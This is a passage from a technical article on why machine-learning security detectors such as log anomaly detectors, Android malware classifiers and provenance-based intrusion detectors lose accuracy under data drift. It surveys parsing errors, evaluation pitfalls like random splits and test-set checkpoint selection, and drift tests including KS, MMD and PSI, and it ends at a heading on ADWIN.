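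*Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (Le and Zhang, 2021) reports both kinds of error in the Blue Gene/L logs. The parser Drain merged "machine check enable", a normal message, with "machine check interrupt", which signals a fault. It also split messages about the computer's registers into several templates when they belonged in one. Such errors affect detection. A classifier that counted templates had an F1 score of 0.46 with Drain and 0.29 with another parser, Spell. Such classifiers have one input for each template in the training data, so they cannot represent a new template.

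However, a more accurate parser does not always produce a better detector. Later researchers cite *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (Khan, Shin and colleagues, 2023) as showing that parsing accuracy alone does not predict detection accuracy. A single parsing error that merges failed and successful logins can matter more for detection than many harmless ones. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026), Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang tried 672 combinations of data, model and preparation, and found that parsing improved results on some datasets and worsened them on others.

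### How much the choice of parser matters

In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (October 2026), Xiao, Sung and colleagues kept six classifiers' settings fixed and varied how they prepared and divided the data. They used two public collections. HDFS, from a distributed file system, has only 29 log templates and 575,061 sessions, 2.9% of which are anomalous. BGL, from Blue Gene/L, has 2,746 templates and 47,479 windows of 100 lines each, and 10.1% of the windows are anomalous.

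Three of the classifiers used how often each template occurred, and one used the order of the templates. The other two, the "semantic" classifiers, used numerical representations of the words in each template. The main measure was average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.10 on BGL because about 10% of its windows are anomalous.

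On a random split of BGL, the best classifiers scored above 0.99, largely because 88% of test windows had exactly the same template counts as some training window. With training on the first 70% of the data and testing on the rest, the best score was 0.676. HDFS has no reliable overall time order, so its split instead kept sessions with identical template counts on the same side, and scores also fell.

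They then repeated the time-ordered BGL test with four parser settings. Three used a compact parser based on Drain with different similarity thresholds, and the fourth used Drain3, a separate implementation. The two classifiers in the table both use XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The ± values are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Parser and similarity threshold | Count XGBoost | Semantic XGBoost |
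|---|---|---|
| Compact, 0.3 | 0.460 | 0.741 ± 0.054 |
| Compact, 0.4 | 0.448 | 0.676 ± 0.086 |
| Compact, 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.631 ± 0.109 |
| Drain3, 0.4 | 0.432 | 0.617 ± 0.177 |

Changing only the parser changed the semantic classifier's average score by 0.124 and the count classifier's by 0.028. But individual training runs with Drain3 had a standard deviation of 0.177, larger than either difference, so the ranking of the four settings is uncertain. Each test used the same parser for training and test data. Changing the parser for a model already in use could reduce performance more, because template numbers might no longer mean what they did in training.

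Xiao and colleagues also trained on progressively longer stretches of the BGL data and tested each time on the next 10%.

| Training data | Anomalous test windows | Count XGBoost | Sequence model | Semantic XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 1.3% | 0.902 | 0.475 | 0.838 |
| First 60% | 10.8% | 0.376 | 0.201 | 0.663 |
| First 70% | 13.2% | 0.588 | 0.373 | 0.760 |
| First 80% | 5.9% | 0.332 | 0.273 | 0.776 |

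A team that tested only the first period would have chosen the count classifier, whose score would have dropped from 0.902 to 0.376 in the next period. The semantic classifier was better in every later period. The amount of training data, the share of anomalies and the mix of messages all changed from row to row, so the table cannot show which caused the drop. The labels mark system failures and alerts, so the scores don't measure how well these classifiers would find intruders.

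### Parsers that follow format changes

*KELP* (Singh and Ramachandran, 2026) presents a parser that keeps revising its templates. KELP counts how often each word appears at each position in a message. A position with only a few different words is probably part of the fixed wording, and a position with many probably holds a value. As the counts change, KELP splits or merges the branches of its tree.

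Singh and Ramachandran took real templates, filled the variable parts with random strings, and compared how many templates each parser found.

| Test stream | True templates | KELP | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 207 | 1,091 |
| 2 | 165 | 182 | 1,057 |
| 3 | 165 | 181 | 753 |

The test was harder on Drain than normal use because the test rules forbade replacing obvious values, such as numbers, before parsing. KELP's main purpose is to follow format changes, but the message formats stayed the same throughout each stream, so the results don't show how well it does this. The researchers also didn't connect KELP to a detector.

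They also argue mathematically that a parser needs fewer log lines if it examines each position separately. Suppose a template has m variables, each with k equally likely values, and a parser needs τ examples to recognise a variable. A parser that divides messages by the value of each variable in turn needs about τk^m lines, while one that examines every position separately needs about τk(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). With ten values and three variables, the first parser needs about 1,000τ lines and the second about 18τ. The first figure probably overstates how many lines Drain needs, because Drain branches on only the first few tokens, however many variables follow.

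*A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing* (2018) presents a version of Drain that updates its structure with each incoming message and needs no manual settings. Singh and Ramachandran's description of parsers like Drain as static is therefore only partly fair.

KELP would not have prevented the false login alerts, because it also separates messages by token count first and would still have given the new login line a new template. Revising templates can itself cause faults. If the parser splits template 17 in two, a detector trained on the old number receives at least one number that was not in its training data.

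Language models may recognise that two differently worded log messages mean the same thing. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviewed 145 papers on such models and reported that the models make parsing more robust to unfamiliar formats. It also listed drawbacks, including cost, delay, privacy concerns and invented output.

### When a missing value looks normal

A renamed field can have the opposite effect from a reworded message. Suppose a later release renames `src` to `client_ip`. The data pipeline still reads `src`, which is now missing, so it cannot calculate how far the login is from the user's usual location. If the pipeline fills missing numbers with zero, the model receives a distance of zero, and a login from another continent with a stolen password appears to come from the user's usual location.

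A simple detector might add three points for a distant login and two for a new device, and raise an alert at four points. If a change in logging or parsing makes the distance always zero, no login can score more than two, so the detector never raises an alert. The pipeline reports no error, and analysts see only that false alarms have stopped.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, 1,222 of the 2,746 BGL templates first appeared in the test period. Of those, 418 contained no word in the semantic classifiers' vocabulary, so the pipeline represented each as a list of zeros. When the researchers included the later templates, without their labels, in the word model's training, semantic XGBoost's score rose from 0.676 to 0.796, though other parts of the representation changed too.

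Faults in collection can be just as hard to notice:

- **Sampling changes.** Some network sensors record only a sample of packets. If a sensor randomly records one packet in 10, it has an 88% chance of recording at least one packet from a 20-packet connection. At one in 100, the chance is 18%. Short connections, such as single password guesses, mostly vanish from the data, and packet counts for the rest shrink.
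- **Lost sensors.** A detector cannot score events from a sensor that has stopped. It may also raise false alarms about other events. If a detector expects a VPN connection before each remote login and the VPN logs stop arriving, ordinary logins look suspicious.
- **Clock errors.** DeepLog also uses the time between log entries, and in one test it correctly detected a deliberately slowed network from unusually long gaps. A correction to a server's clock can create the same gap when nothing is slow. If two servers' clocks disagree, a pipeline that sorts their events by time can put a reply before its request.
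- **Truncated fields.** A collector that keeps only the first 256 characters of a command may cut off the part that shows it is malicious. Models can have length limits too. Xiao and colleagues' sequence model used at most 50 events from each HDFS session, which did little harm because only 0.01% of sessions were longer.

### Hand-written rules need maintenance too

Many security teams also use hand-written rules, which raise an alert when a log record meets set conditions. Rules need no training data, but they depend on the same field names and event types.

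Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the histories of 6,859 rules from two public collections, one from the community project Sigma and one from the software company Splunk. Maintainers had changed the matching conditions of about 56% of the rules at least once. Among rules with at least three years of history, about 30% in Sigma's collection and 32% in Splunk's were changed more than two years after they were created.

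One Sigma rule detects additions to the list of files that Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, does not scan. Its maintainers first used records of changes to the Windows registry, then switched to Defender's own event log. In successive versions of the rule, they spelled the field they needed as `New Value`, `New_Value` and `NewValue`. A rule with the wrong spelling for an organisation's logs never matches, much like a model whose input is always zero.

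Most revisions had other purposes. Long and Evans classified them with a language model, GPT-5, which labeled 41% of Sigma revisions as widening what a rule detects and 30% as reducing false positives. The public histories don't record how well the rules worked in practice. They show that rules need regular upkeep, but not how much of that work comes from changes in logging. Rules have the advantage of naming the fields they need, so an engineer can find a broken rule by searching for the old field name.

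### Checks before the data reach the model

Engineers can catch many of these faults by checking the data before the model scores it. The studies above measured the faults but did not test these checks, so the reasoning for each check is based on how the faults arise.

A schema contract is an agreement that software can enforce between the team that produces a log and the team that uses it. It lists each field's name, type, unit and permitted values. For example, `src` must contain a valid network address, and every timestamp must state its time zone. If developers check logs against the contract in their release tests, a renamed field blocks the release. A contract cannot catch a value that is valid but wrong. For example, if a new load balancer forwards all traffic to the server, `src` may hold the load balancer's address for every user.

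Engineers can detect lost sensors by counting events. They should compare each source's count with its own count for the same hour in earlier weeks, because losing one server among thousands barely changes the total. Sources that send few events should be checked over longer periods. If a server sends an average of three independent events an hour, it will send none in about 5% of hours (e⁻³), so an hourly check for missing events would give a false warning about once a day. The chance of no events in four hours is about 1 in 160,000.

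The null rate is the share of records in which a field is empty. It is most useful when engineers calculate it separately for each software version. Suppose a field is normally empty in 2% of records, and a new release that always leaves it empty has reached a tenth of the servers. The overall null rate rises only to about 12%, but the rate for the new version is 100%. The pipeline should also mark missing values as missing rather than replace them with zeros, which the null rate would not count and the model would treat as real data.

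The unseen-template rate is the share of messages whose template was absent from the training data. Teams should also measure the share of distinct templates that are new, because the two figures can differ widely. When Le and Zhang divided the Blue Gene/L logs by time, messages with new words made up only 8.5% of the later logs but produced 87% of the templates. If the rate jumps on each server just after an update, the release is the likely cause. An engineer who has confirmed that the old and new login messages mean the same thing can give `Login ok * *` the old template's number. Changes that leave the templates and fields intact are harder to see and may need the statistical drift tests that teams run on live detectors.

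The most complete check is to replay test events whose correct verdict is known. Engineers send a harmless login and a simulated attack through the whole pipeline and confirm that only the attack raises an alert. This test catches the renamed field however the pipeline handles missing values, because the attack no longer scores high enough to raise an alert.

A test of the detection pipeline has to start with new activity, because a replayed log line keeps the old format and will pass even if live servers have started writing a different one. After each release, a test account can log in to an updated server from an unusual address, and engineers can check the resulting log line, template, features, score and alert in turn. They should tag these events so that analysts don't investigate them and the next model isn't trained on them.

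## Testing a detector on later data before deployment

A detector can fail a few months after deployment even if its data pipeline passes every check, because the activity it monitors keeps changing. Teams usually estimate a detector's performance before deployment by training it on some of their past data and counting its errors on the rest. The estimate depends heavily on how they split the data.

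### Why a random split is too easy

Many researchers divide their data at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten random parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. This gives a fair estimate of a detector's future performance when future data will look like past data.

Suppose a malware collection covers January to December, and a new family with 200 samples appears in October. A random split puts about 180 of them in the training data and 20 in the test data. The model recognises most of the 20 because it was trained on 180 others from the same family. The random split therefore lets the model train on later data that a detector deployed in September would not have had when it encountered the family's first sample.

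Benign software causes the same problem. When a new library or program version comes out in October, a random split puts examples of it in both the training and test sets, so the test doesn't measure how the model handles software that was absent from its training data.

### TESSERACT's three constraints

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a realistic test of a malware classifier:

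- All training data must be older than all test data.
- The benign and malicious samples in each test period must come from the same dates.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware.

Drawing the malicious and benign apps from the same period prevents a model from scoring well just by telling old apps from new ones. If the malicious apps are from 2013 and the benign ones from 2015, any function that Android introduced in 2014 can appear only in the benign apps.

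Too much malware in the test data inflates precision, which is the base-rate effect that Axelsson described. A classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate has a precision of 82% when 10% of the apps are malicious and 99.7% when 90% are.

Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%. In an extended version of the study, also titled *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) warned against treating 10% as a universal benchmark.

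### What happened to the Android classifiers

Pendlebury and colleagues drew 129,728 apps, 12,735 of them malicious, from AndroZoo, a public collection with a date for each app. They counted an app as benign if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out apps flagged by one to three engines, which probably made the test somewhat easier.

They tested two well-known classifiers in detail. DREBIN looks for features such as permissions and web addresses in an app's code and separates malicious from benign apps with a linear boundary. MaMaDroid models which functions in an app call which others. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores when 10% of the apps in both the training and test sets were malicious.

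| How the data were divided | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row meets all three conditions. DREBIN lost about a third of its cross-validation score there, and MaMaDroid lost more than half.

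An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide this loss completely. With 90% malware in both training and test data, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.94 on the later apps and MaMaDroid 0.96. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the same test. MaMaDroid's developers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 when 86% of the apps were malicious.

The condition on malware's share applies only to the test data, and developers may choose another share for training. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the training share to 50% for MaMaDroid, the classifier missed 2,689 malicious apps in the two test years instead of 5,689, but it flagged 4,160 benign apps instead of 274.

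### Area under time

One score for two years does not show whether a classifier declined steadily or failed all at once. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore computed a score for each month and summarised the months with a measure called area under time (AUT):

AUT = (1/(N−1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2

Here f(k) is the score in period k, N is the number of periods, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N−1. Each term is the average of the scores in two neighbouring periods, so AUT is the area under the performance curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

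Suppose a detector's monthly F1 scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, which add up to 2.10. Dividing by three gives an AUT of 0.70.

A second detector with an F1 score of 0.70 every month has the same AUT. If the organisation needs a score of at least 0.65, the first detector falls below that in the third month, while the second always meets it. If the organisation needs 0.75, only the first detector is usable, and only for two months. A test report should therefore give the monthly scores and the first month below the required level alongside the AUT.

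AUT also weights every month equally, however many samples it has, except that the first and last months count half. Part of the decline at the end of Pendlebury and colleagues' test came from months with fewer apps. They advised using the shortest periods that still contain at least 1,000 items each.

The table below shows the results for DREBIN, MaMaDroid and a deep neural network that used DREBIN's features over the 24 test months. The first three columns of figures are AUT values, and the last two are totals.

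| Classifier | F1 | Precision | Recall | Benign apps flagged | Malicious apps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 965 | 3,851 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 274 | 5,689 |
| Deep neural network | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 968 | 3,291 |

All three classifiers failed mainly by missing malware, while their precision stayed fairly high. Yu and colleagues found the reverse in anomaly detectors monitoring cloud software. When the software changed, the detectors kept catching attacks but raised many more false alarms.

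The neural network had the best AUT, but DREBIN did better in the first few months. A team that retrains every quarter might prefer DREBIN, and a team that cannot retrain might prefer the network. The two scored about equally in cross-validation, so those results would not have helped either team choose.

### RAND's shelf-life estimate

The research organisation RAND studied the same problem for the US Air Force. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024) found distribution shift in standard datasets for both network intrusion detection and malware classification. The shift was easier to detect in some datasets than in others.

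They recommended that organisations divide their data into segments and test how performance changes between them. The results give a "data decay rate", from which an organisation can estimate a system's shelf life, the time before it needs complete retraining. They also pointed out that if only recent data are useful, there are fewer data to learn from, which limits how good a retrained model can become.

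A decay rate predicts later performance reliably only if the decline is steady. In the example above, F1 fell by 0.10 between the first and second months. At that rate, it would reach 0.65 midway between the third and fourth months, but it was already 0.60 in the third. Decline can also be sudden, since an update to widely used software can make a model obsolete in a day.

Steier and colleagues also recommended the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For one numerical feature, this test finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the training data and the later data. If 30% of sessions in the training data lasted under ten minutes and 55% of later sessions did, the gap at ten minutes is 0.25. The test needs no labels, so a team can run it on data that nobody has investigated yet. It shows that the inputs changed, but not whether the model now makes more errors.

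### From the sandbox to real computers

A test on later data can still mislead if the data come from a different environment than the one where the detector will run. Many malware detectors are trained on traces, which are records of the files, settings and processes a program touches as it runs. Researchers usually collect traces by running programs in a sandbox, but a detector on an employee's computer receives traces from that computer.

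Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, compared program traces from real users' computers with traces from sandboxes. A security vendor had recorded about a million traces of about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The sandbox traces came from two commercial sandboxes and covered programs from the same era. The researchers trained only on programs first seen before April 2018.

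The table gives approximate recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Training traces | Test traces | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | 49% |

Suppose 1,000 programs reach such a detector and 35 are malicious, roughly the proportion in the vendor's data. The detector catches 33 of the malicious programs in the sandbox test but only 6 on real computers, or 17 if it was trained on data from real computers. In all three cases, it also flags about 10 benign programs.

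This shift comes from where the data was collected rather than when. The drop appeared as soon as the model was run on traces from real computers, whereas in earlier studies of ageing malware classifiers, comparable losses built up over a year or two. Even between two sandboxes, a model's recall fell from 95% in the one that supplied its training data to 61% in the other.

Kaya and colleagues traced the loss to several causes. The vendor's product handled the easy cases first with signatures and other quick checks, so the behavioural detector received only programs those checks could not classify. When they gave the sandbox test a similarly difficult mix of programs, recall fell from 95% to about 60%. By that estimate, harder programs account for a little under half of the drop from 95% to 17%, and the new environment accounts for most of the rest.

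Some of what the models had learned applied only in sandboxes. Malware often stops early when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short trace. The models learned to treat short traces as malicious, but that rule does not work on a victim's computer, where the malware keeps running. Programs also behave differently from one real computer to the next, so a model could classify the same program differently on different machines.

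The 17% is an optimistic figure, because the real-computer data contained so few malicious programs that Kaya and colleagues chose the best model settings using the test set. When they chose the settings by sandbox performance, as a developer without access to customers' computers would have to, recall was 11%. The 49% may underestimate what a vendor with more data could achieve, because the models trained on real computers had only about 500 malicious programs to learn from, against more than 46,000 in one of the sandbox sets. Techniques for making models less dependent on their environment raised the 17% only to 22% and the 49% only to 52%.

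### What counts as a correct alarm

Details other than dates and places can also inflate a result. Provenance-based intrusion detectors build a graph of a computer's activity and look for unusual nodes. The nodes are processes, files and network connections, and the links are events such as a process reading a file. Many recent papers report almost perfect scores for these detectors.

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited the released code of nine detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms on a computer called CADETS in a test by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its evaluation code reported a precision of 0.938, but only 7 of the alarms were on nodes that ThreaTrace's own list marked as part of the attack, a precision of 0.007.

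The two figures differ because the code counted an attack node as detected if an alarm fell within two links of it, and ignored false alarms that were equally close to an attack node. One alarm can therefore count as many detections. An alarm near an attack may still help an analyst, but 0.938 is not the share of alarms that were correct. The score also depends on which nodes are listed as attack nodes. ThreaTrace's list for this computer has 12,852 nodes, while the list from another system, Orthrus, has 46.

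Moon and colleagues found a less visible problem in how developers chose which checkpoint, or version of a model saved during training, to report. The code for Orthrus and another system, Velox, selected the checkpoint that did best on the test data, which nobody could do before an attack happened. Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of each system on data from each of two computers and compared the checkpoint that did best on the test data with the last one saved. The scores below are for attack detection precision, which summarises how many separate attacks a detector finds at each level of precision.

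| Computer and system | Best on test data | Last saved |
|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 |

The better system on each computer stayed the same, but every score fell by more than 40%. The shortcut would therefore be good enough for a buyer who only needs the ranking, but it would badly mislead one who has to staff an alert queue. Moon and colleagues' own CADETS test was not in time order either, so even the lower CADETS scores don't predict performance on future attacks.

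A threshold can also depend on how much validation data was used to set it. Several of these systems set the threshold at the highest score in a set of benign validation data, which developers keep separate from training and test data. If the validation set has N items and the benign test data comes from the same distribution, each benign test item has a 1 in N+1 chance of exceeding the threshold. With 300,000 benign test items, a validation set of 100,000 leads to about 3 false alarms and one of 1,000 to about 300. Moon and colleagues found that using less of one day's validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, with the same model and test data.

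Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison on four DARPA datasets in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. They kept the final period for testing and used only earlier data to select checkpoints and thresholds. They also tried a simple allowlist, which raises an alarm for any program name or file path that did not appear in training. On key measures of alert quality, the allowlist matched or beat the machine-learning detectors they selected. THEIA, which has the most complete and varied descriptions of activity, was the only dataset where a more elaborate model, their own, clearly improved on the other learned systems.

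An allowlist would be a poor choice for most organisations because it would flag every new program. Its success suggests that legitimate software changed little during these tests, and a dataset of that kind provides little evidence about how any detector performs under benign shift.

### How much of the decay is real

Pendlebury and colleagues' conditions are necessary, but two datasets can satisfy all of them and still yield very different measurements of decay. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two such datasets of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years, 2014 to 2018. They trained five classifiers on each year and tested them on the next. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUT over the four pairs of years.

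| Classifier | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
| Ramda | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |
| HCC | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |

Android malware classifiers may appear to keep performing well over time when tested on the APIGraph dataset, but to deteriorate when tested on the Transcendent dataset. Chow and colleagues, several of whom also wrote TESSERACT, examined how researchers had built the two datasets to explain the difference.

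The source of the apps had the clearest effect. Nearly all of APIGraph's benign apps are from Google's app store, and 82% of its malicious ones are from VirusShare, a malware collection. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising where an app came from. To test this, Chow and colleagues built a set with benign apps from one group of stores and malicious apps from another. DREBIN's F1 score was 0.90, but it fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test data. When both classes shared a source, DREBIN scored 0.78 after training and testing on Google's store, but 0.27 when the test apps came from other stores.

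The dates were also unreliable, because Transcendent uses the date stored in an app's code, which attackers can alter and newer Android development tools omit by default. Old malware also reappears years later. Chow and colleagues repeated Transcendent's sampling method on AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and in 2025. The malware from 2017 and 2018 had more families in common with the training data in the 2025 version. Researchers using the same method would therefore measure different amounts of drift depending on when they sampled AndroZoo.

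The labels made a smaller difference. APIGraph counts an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus engines flag it, which favours well-known malware. Lowering the threshold to four engines hardly changed HCC's AUT, but lowering it to two reduced the AUT from 0.84 to 0.77.

The choice of years also affected the results. On the Transcendent dataset, MalScan's AUT was 0.42 when it was trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when it was trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. Chow and colleagues called this "temporal luck" and proposed reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits, as in the table above. Of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed, 40 violated at least three of their recommendations.

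Detectors do decay, and Pendlebury and colleagues' retraining experiment offers a rough way to separate this decay from the effect of cross-validation being too easy. DREBIN scored 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.58 on later apps. When they retrained it every month on all the apps so far, with correct labels for each, its AUT over the same two years was 0.82. Retraining thus recovered about 0.24 of the 0.33 that DREBIN had lost. For MaMaDroid, it recovered 0.36 of 0.51. Retraining also gave the models more data in total, so not all of the recovery comes from the data being recent. But most of the loss in this dataset seems to come from outdated training data, and the rest from cross-validation being too easy.

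It is less clear how far this applies elsewhere. Kan and colleagues found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. Chow and colleagues followed their own recommendations in building a dataset that covers 2021 to 2023, but average AUTs on it were still only between 0.27 and 0.46. These low averages may reflect difficult data as well as decay. An organisation has to measure the decay rate on its own data rather than take it from a published dataset.

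### A test plan

The plan below combines these lessons for an organisation with a year of telemetry and about 2 million benign events a day.

A team might, for example, train a detector on data from January to June, validate it on July, and test it on August to November, one month at a time. Everything fitted to data, including the log parser, the list of known features and the threshold, must then use only data from before August. Training labels should be the verdicts analysts had reached by the end of July, because later corrections would not have been available then. Test labels should be as recent as possible. Kaya and colleagues followed this labeling practice where they could find old verdicts.

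The team should repeat the whole procedure with other start dates, in case the result depended on the period chosen, and with several random seeds, because two training runs on identical data can produce quite different detectors. It should also run a simple allowlist on the same data, because a model that does no better than the allowlist is not worth maintaining.

Next, the team leaves all data from one office or customer out of training and tests the detector on it. It does the same with a software version or container runtime, since Yu and colleagues found that changing the runtime lowered detectors' scores more than changing the application did. All the tests use data from the same months, so that the effects of time aren't confused with those of place.

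| Test data | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| Known sites and versions, August to November | The model ages quickly |
| A site left out of training, same months | The model has learned local habits |
| A version or runtime left out of training, same months | A routine upgrade will disrupt the detector |
| Live telemetry, if training used a sandbox or simulation | The training environment is unrepresentative |

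The team should set the threshold based on how many alerts its analysts can handle. If it wants about 20 false alerts a day, it sets the threshold at the score that 620 benign events exceeded in July (20 × 31 days). It then keeps that threshold for every test, because adjusting it to each month's test data would hide the change the test is meant to find.

Results should be given in alerts per day, and an alert should count as correct only if the flagged item was itself part of an attack. Here is an invented example for a team that can investigate 60 false alerts a day.

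| Month | False alerts per day | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| August | 22 | 9 of 10 |
| September | 25 | 8 of 10 |
| October | 90 | 9 of 10 |
| November | 95 | 8 of 10 |

The average is 58 a day, just within the team's capacity, but from October analysts would fall behind every day. Alerts beyond the limit can be important. When Moon and colleagues replayed one detector's alerts in time order with a cap of ten, earlier alerts filled the queue and both alerts that matched the attack were lost.

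The attack column supports much weaker conclusions. Catching 9 attacks out of 10 is consistent with a true recall between about 60% and 98%, so the differences between months could easily be due to chance. The team can add simulated attacks to enlarge the sample, but should report them separately because they may be easier to detect than real ones. Later data also cannot show how well a detector would resist deliberate evasion, and that resistance may change as the model ages.

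Finally, the team should run the test twice, once without updating the model and once with the updates the team has the capacity to make. Pendlebury and colleagues found that labelling just 1% of each month's apps, chosen because DREBIN's predictions for them were the least certain, raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. This took 709 labels over two years, compared with 71,988 for labelling every app. In the invented example, the team would look at what changed in October and check whether a small update at the end of September, using only the labels available by then, keeps false alerts below 60 a day.

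## Monitoring a live detector for drift

Testing before deployment covers only changes that have already happened, so a live detector needs a drift monitor, a procedure that compares current data or model outputs with those from a reference period and warns when they differ. The signals that arrive soonest are the least informative about whether the detector still works.

### What a team can watch, and how soon

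| Signal | Typical delay | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Minutes | Activity or logging has changed | Whether the model now makes more errors |
| Model scores | Minutes | The model responds differently to current data | Whether the new scores are right |
| Alert volume | Hours to a day | Analysts face a flood of alerts, or a sudden silence | Whether the alerts are real |
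| Analysts' verdicts | Days | Precision has changed | How many attacks the detector misses |
| Intrusions found by other means | Weeks to months | Recall has changed | What has happened since |

In the first section's example, a software update raised alerts from about 190 to about 1,090 a day. Counting alerts reveals the increase within hours, long before analysts have judged the new ones, but doesn't show whether an update or a wave of attacks caused it.

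Score monitoring can miss drift when the scores are uncalibrated, as Han and colleagues found with their system OWAD. Checks for missing data should run before any drift test, since a broken log source can look like a change in behaviour. The methods below compare whole periods and do not decide whether the model should judge a particular event.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for one feature

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which RAND's researchers recommended for data collected before deployment, works on live data too. It finds D, the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in the reference period and the current one. The monitor warns if D exceeds

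c × √((n + m)/(nm))

where n and m are the numbers of events in the two periods. For a test at the 5% level, c is about 1.36.

At the 5% level, the test gives a warning in about 5% of comparisons even when nothing has changed. With 1,000 events in each period, the limit for D is 0.061. If 30% of reference sessions and 38% of current ones lasted under ten minutes, D is at least 0.08, which is above the limit, so the test gives a warning.

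The test needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit program names or port numbers. It also assumes that events are independent, but one user's session can produce hundreds of similar events.

### Maximum mean discrepancy for many features

Separate tests on each feature can miss a change in how features combine. Night logins and logins from new devices might each stay as common as before, while logins that are both become much more frequent. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once.

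MMD uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two events are. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical events and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. The measure is then:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the current data) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

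If all three averages are 0.8, the result is 0. If the average between the periods drops to 0.5, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6.

A permutation test shows whether the measured MMD could be due to chance. The software mixes the events from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD. It repeats this perhaps 100 times. If 2 of the 100 random splits give a value at least as large as the measured one, the p-value is about 0.02.

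MMD compares every pair of events. Two periods of 10,000 events each require about 200 million comparisons, so teams usually run it on samples. MMD can also miss a change in a single feature. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated daily monitoring of census records with 14 features and gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The KS test flagged up to 90% of the days with drift, while MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing.

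### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring and gives a single number for how far a distribution has moved. A team divides the scores into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

where p is a bin's share of events in the reference period and q is its share now. Here is an example with three score bins.

| Score bin | Reference share p | Current share q | (q − p) ln(q/p) |
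|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Middle | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.031 |
| High | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.064 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.107 |

According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), an index below 0.1 usually means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper level at 0.2. By either convention, the example barely reaches the lower warning level, even though the high bin, which produces the alerts, has grown fivefold. A team that used to get 100 alerts a day would now get 500.

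The problem is worse at realistic alert rates. If the top bin grew from 0.001% to 0.01%, as the false positive rate did in the first section's example, it would add only 0.00009 × ln 10, or about 0.0002, to the index.

PSI is also symmetric, so it would be the same if the high bin had shrunk from 0.05 to 0.01. A team that watches only the index can't tell whether the detector is raising far more alerts than before or far fewer.

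Small samples cause the opposite problem, false alarms. With B bins, n current events and a large reference sample, PSI averages about (B − 1)/n even when nothing has changed. For ten bins and 50 events, that is 0.18, close to the usual warning levels. In Singh's simulation without drift, PSI with a warning level of 0.2 gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than 2 days with 200.

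### ADWIN's adaptive window

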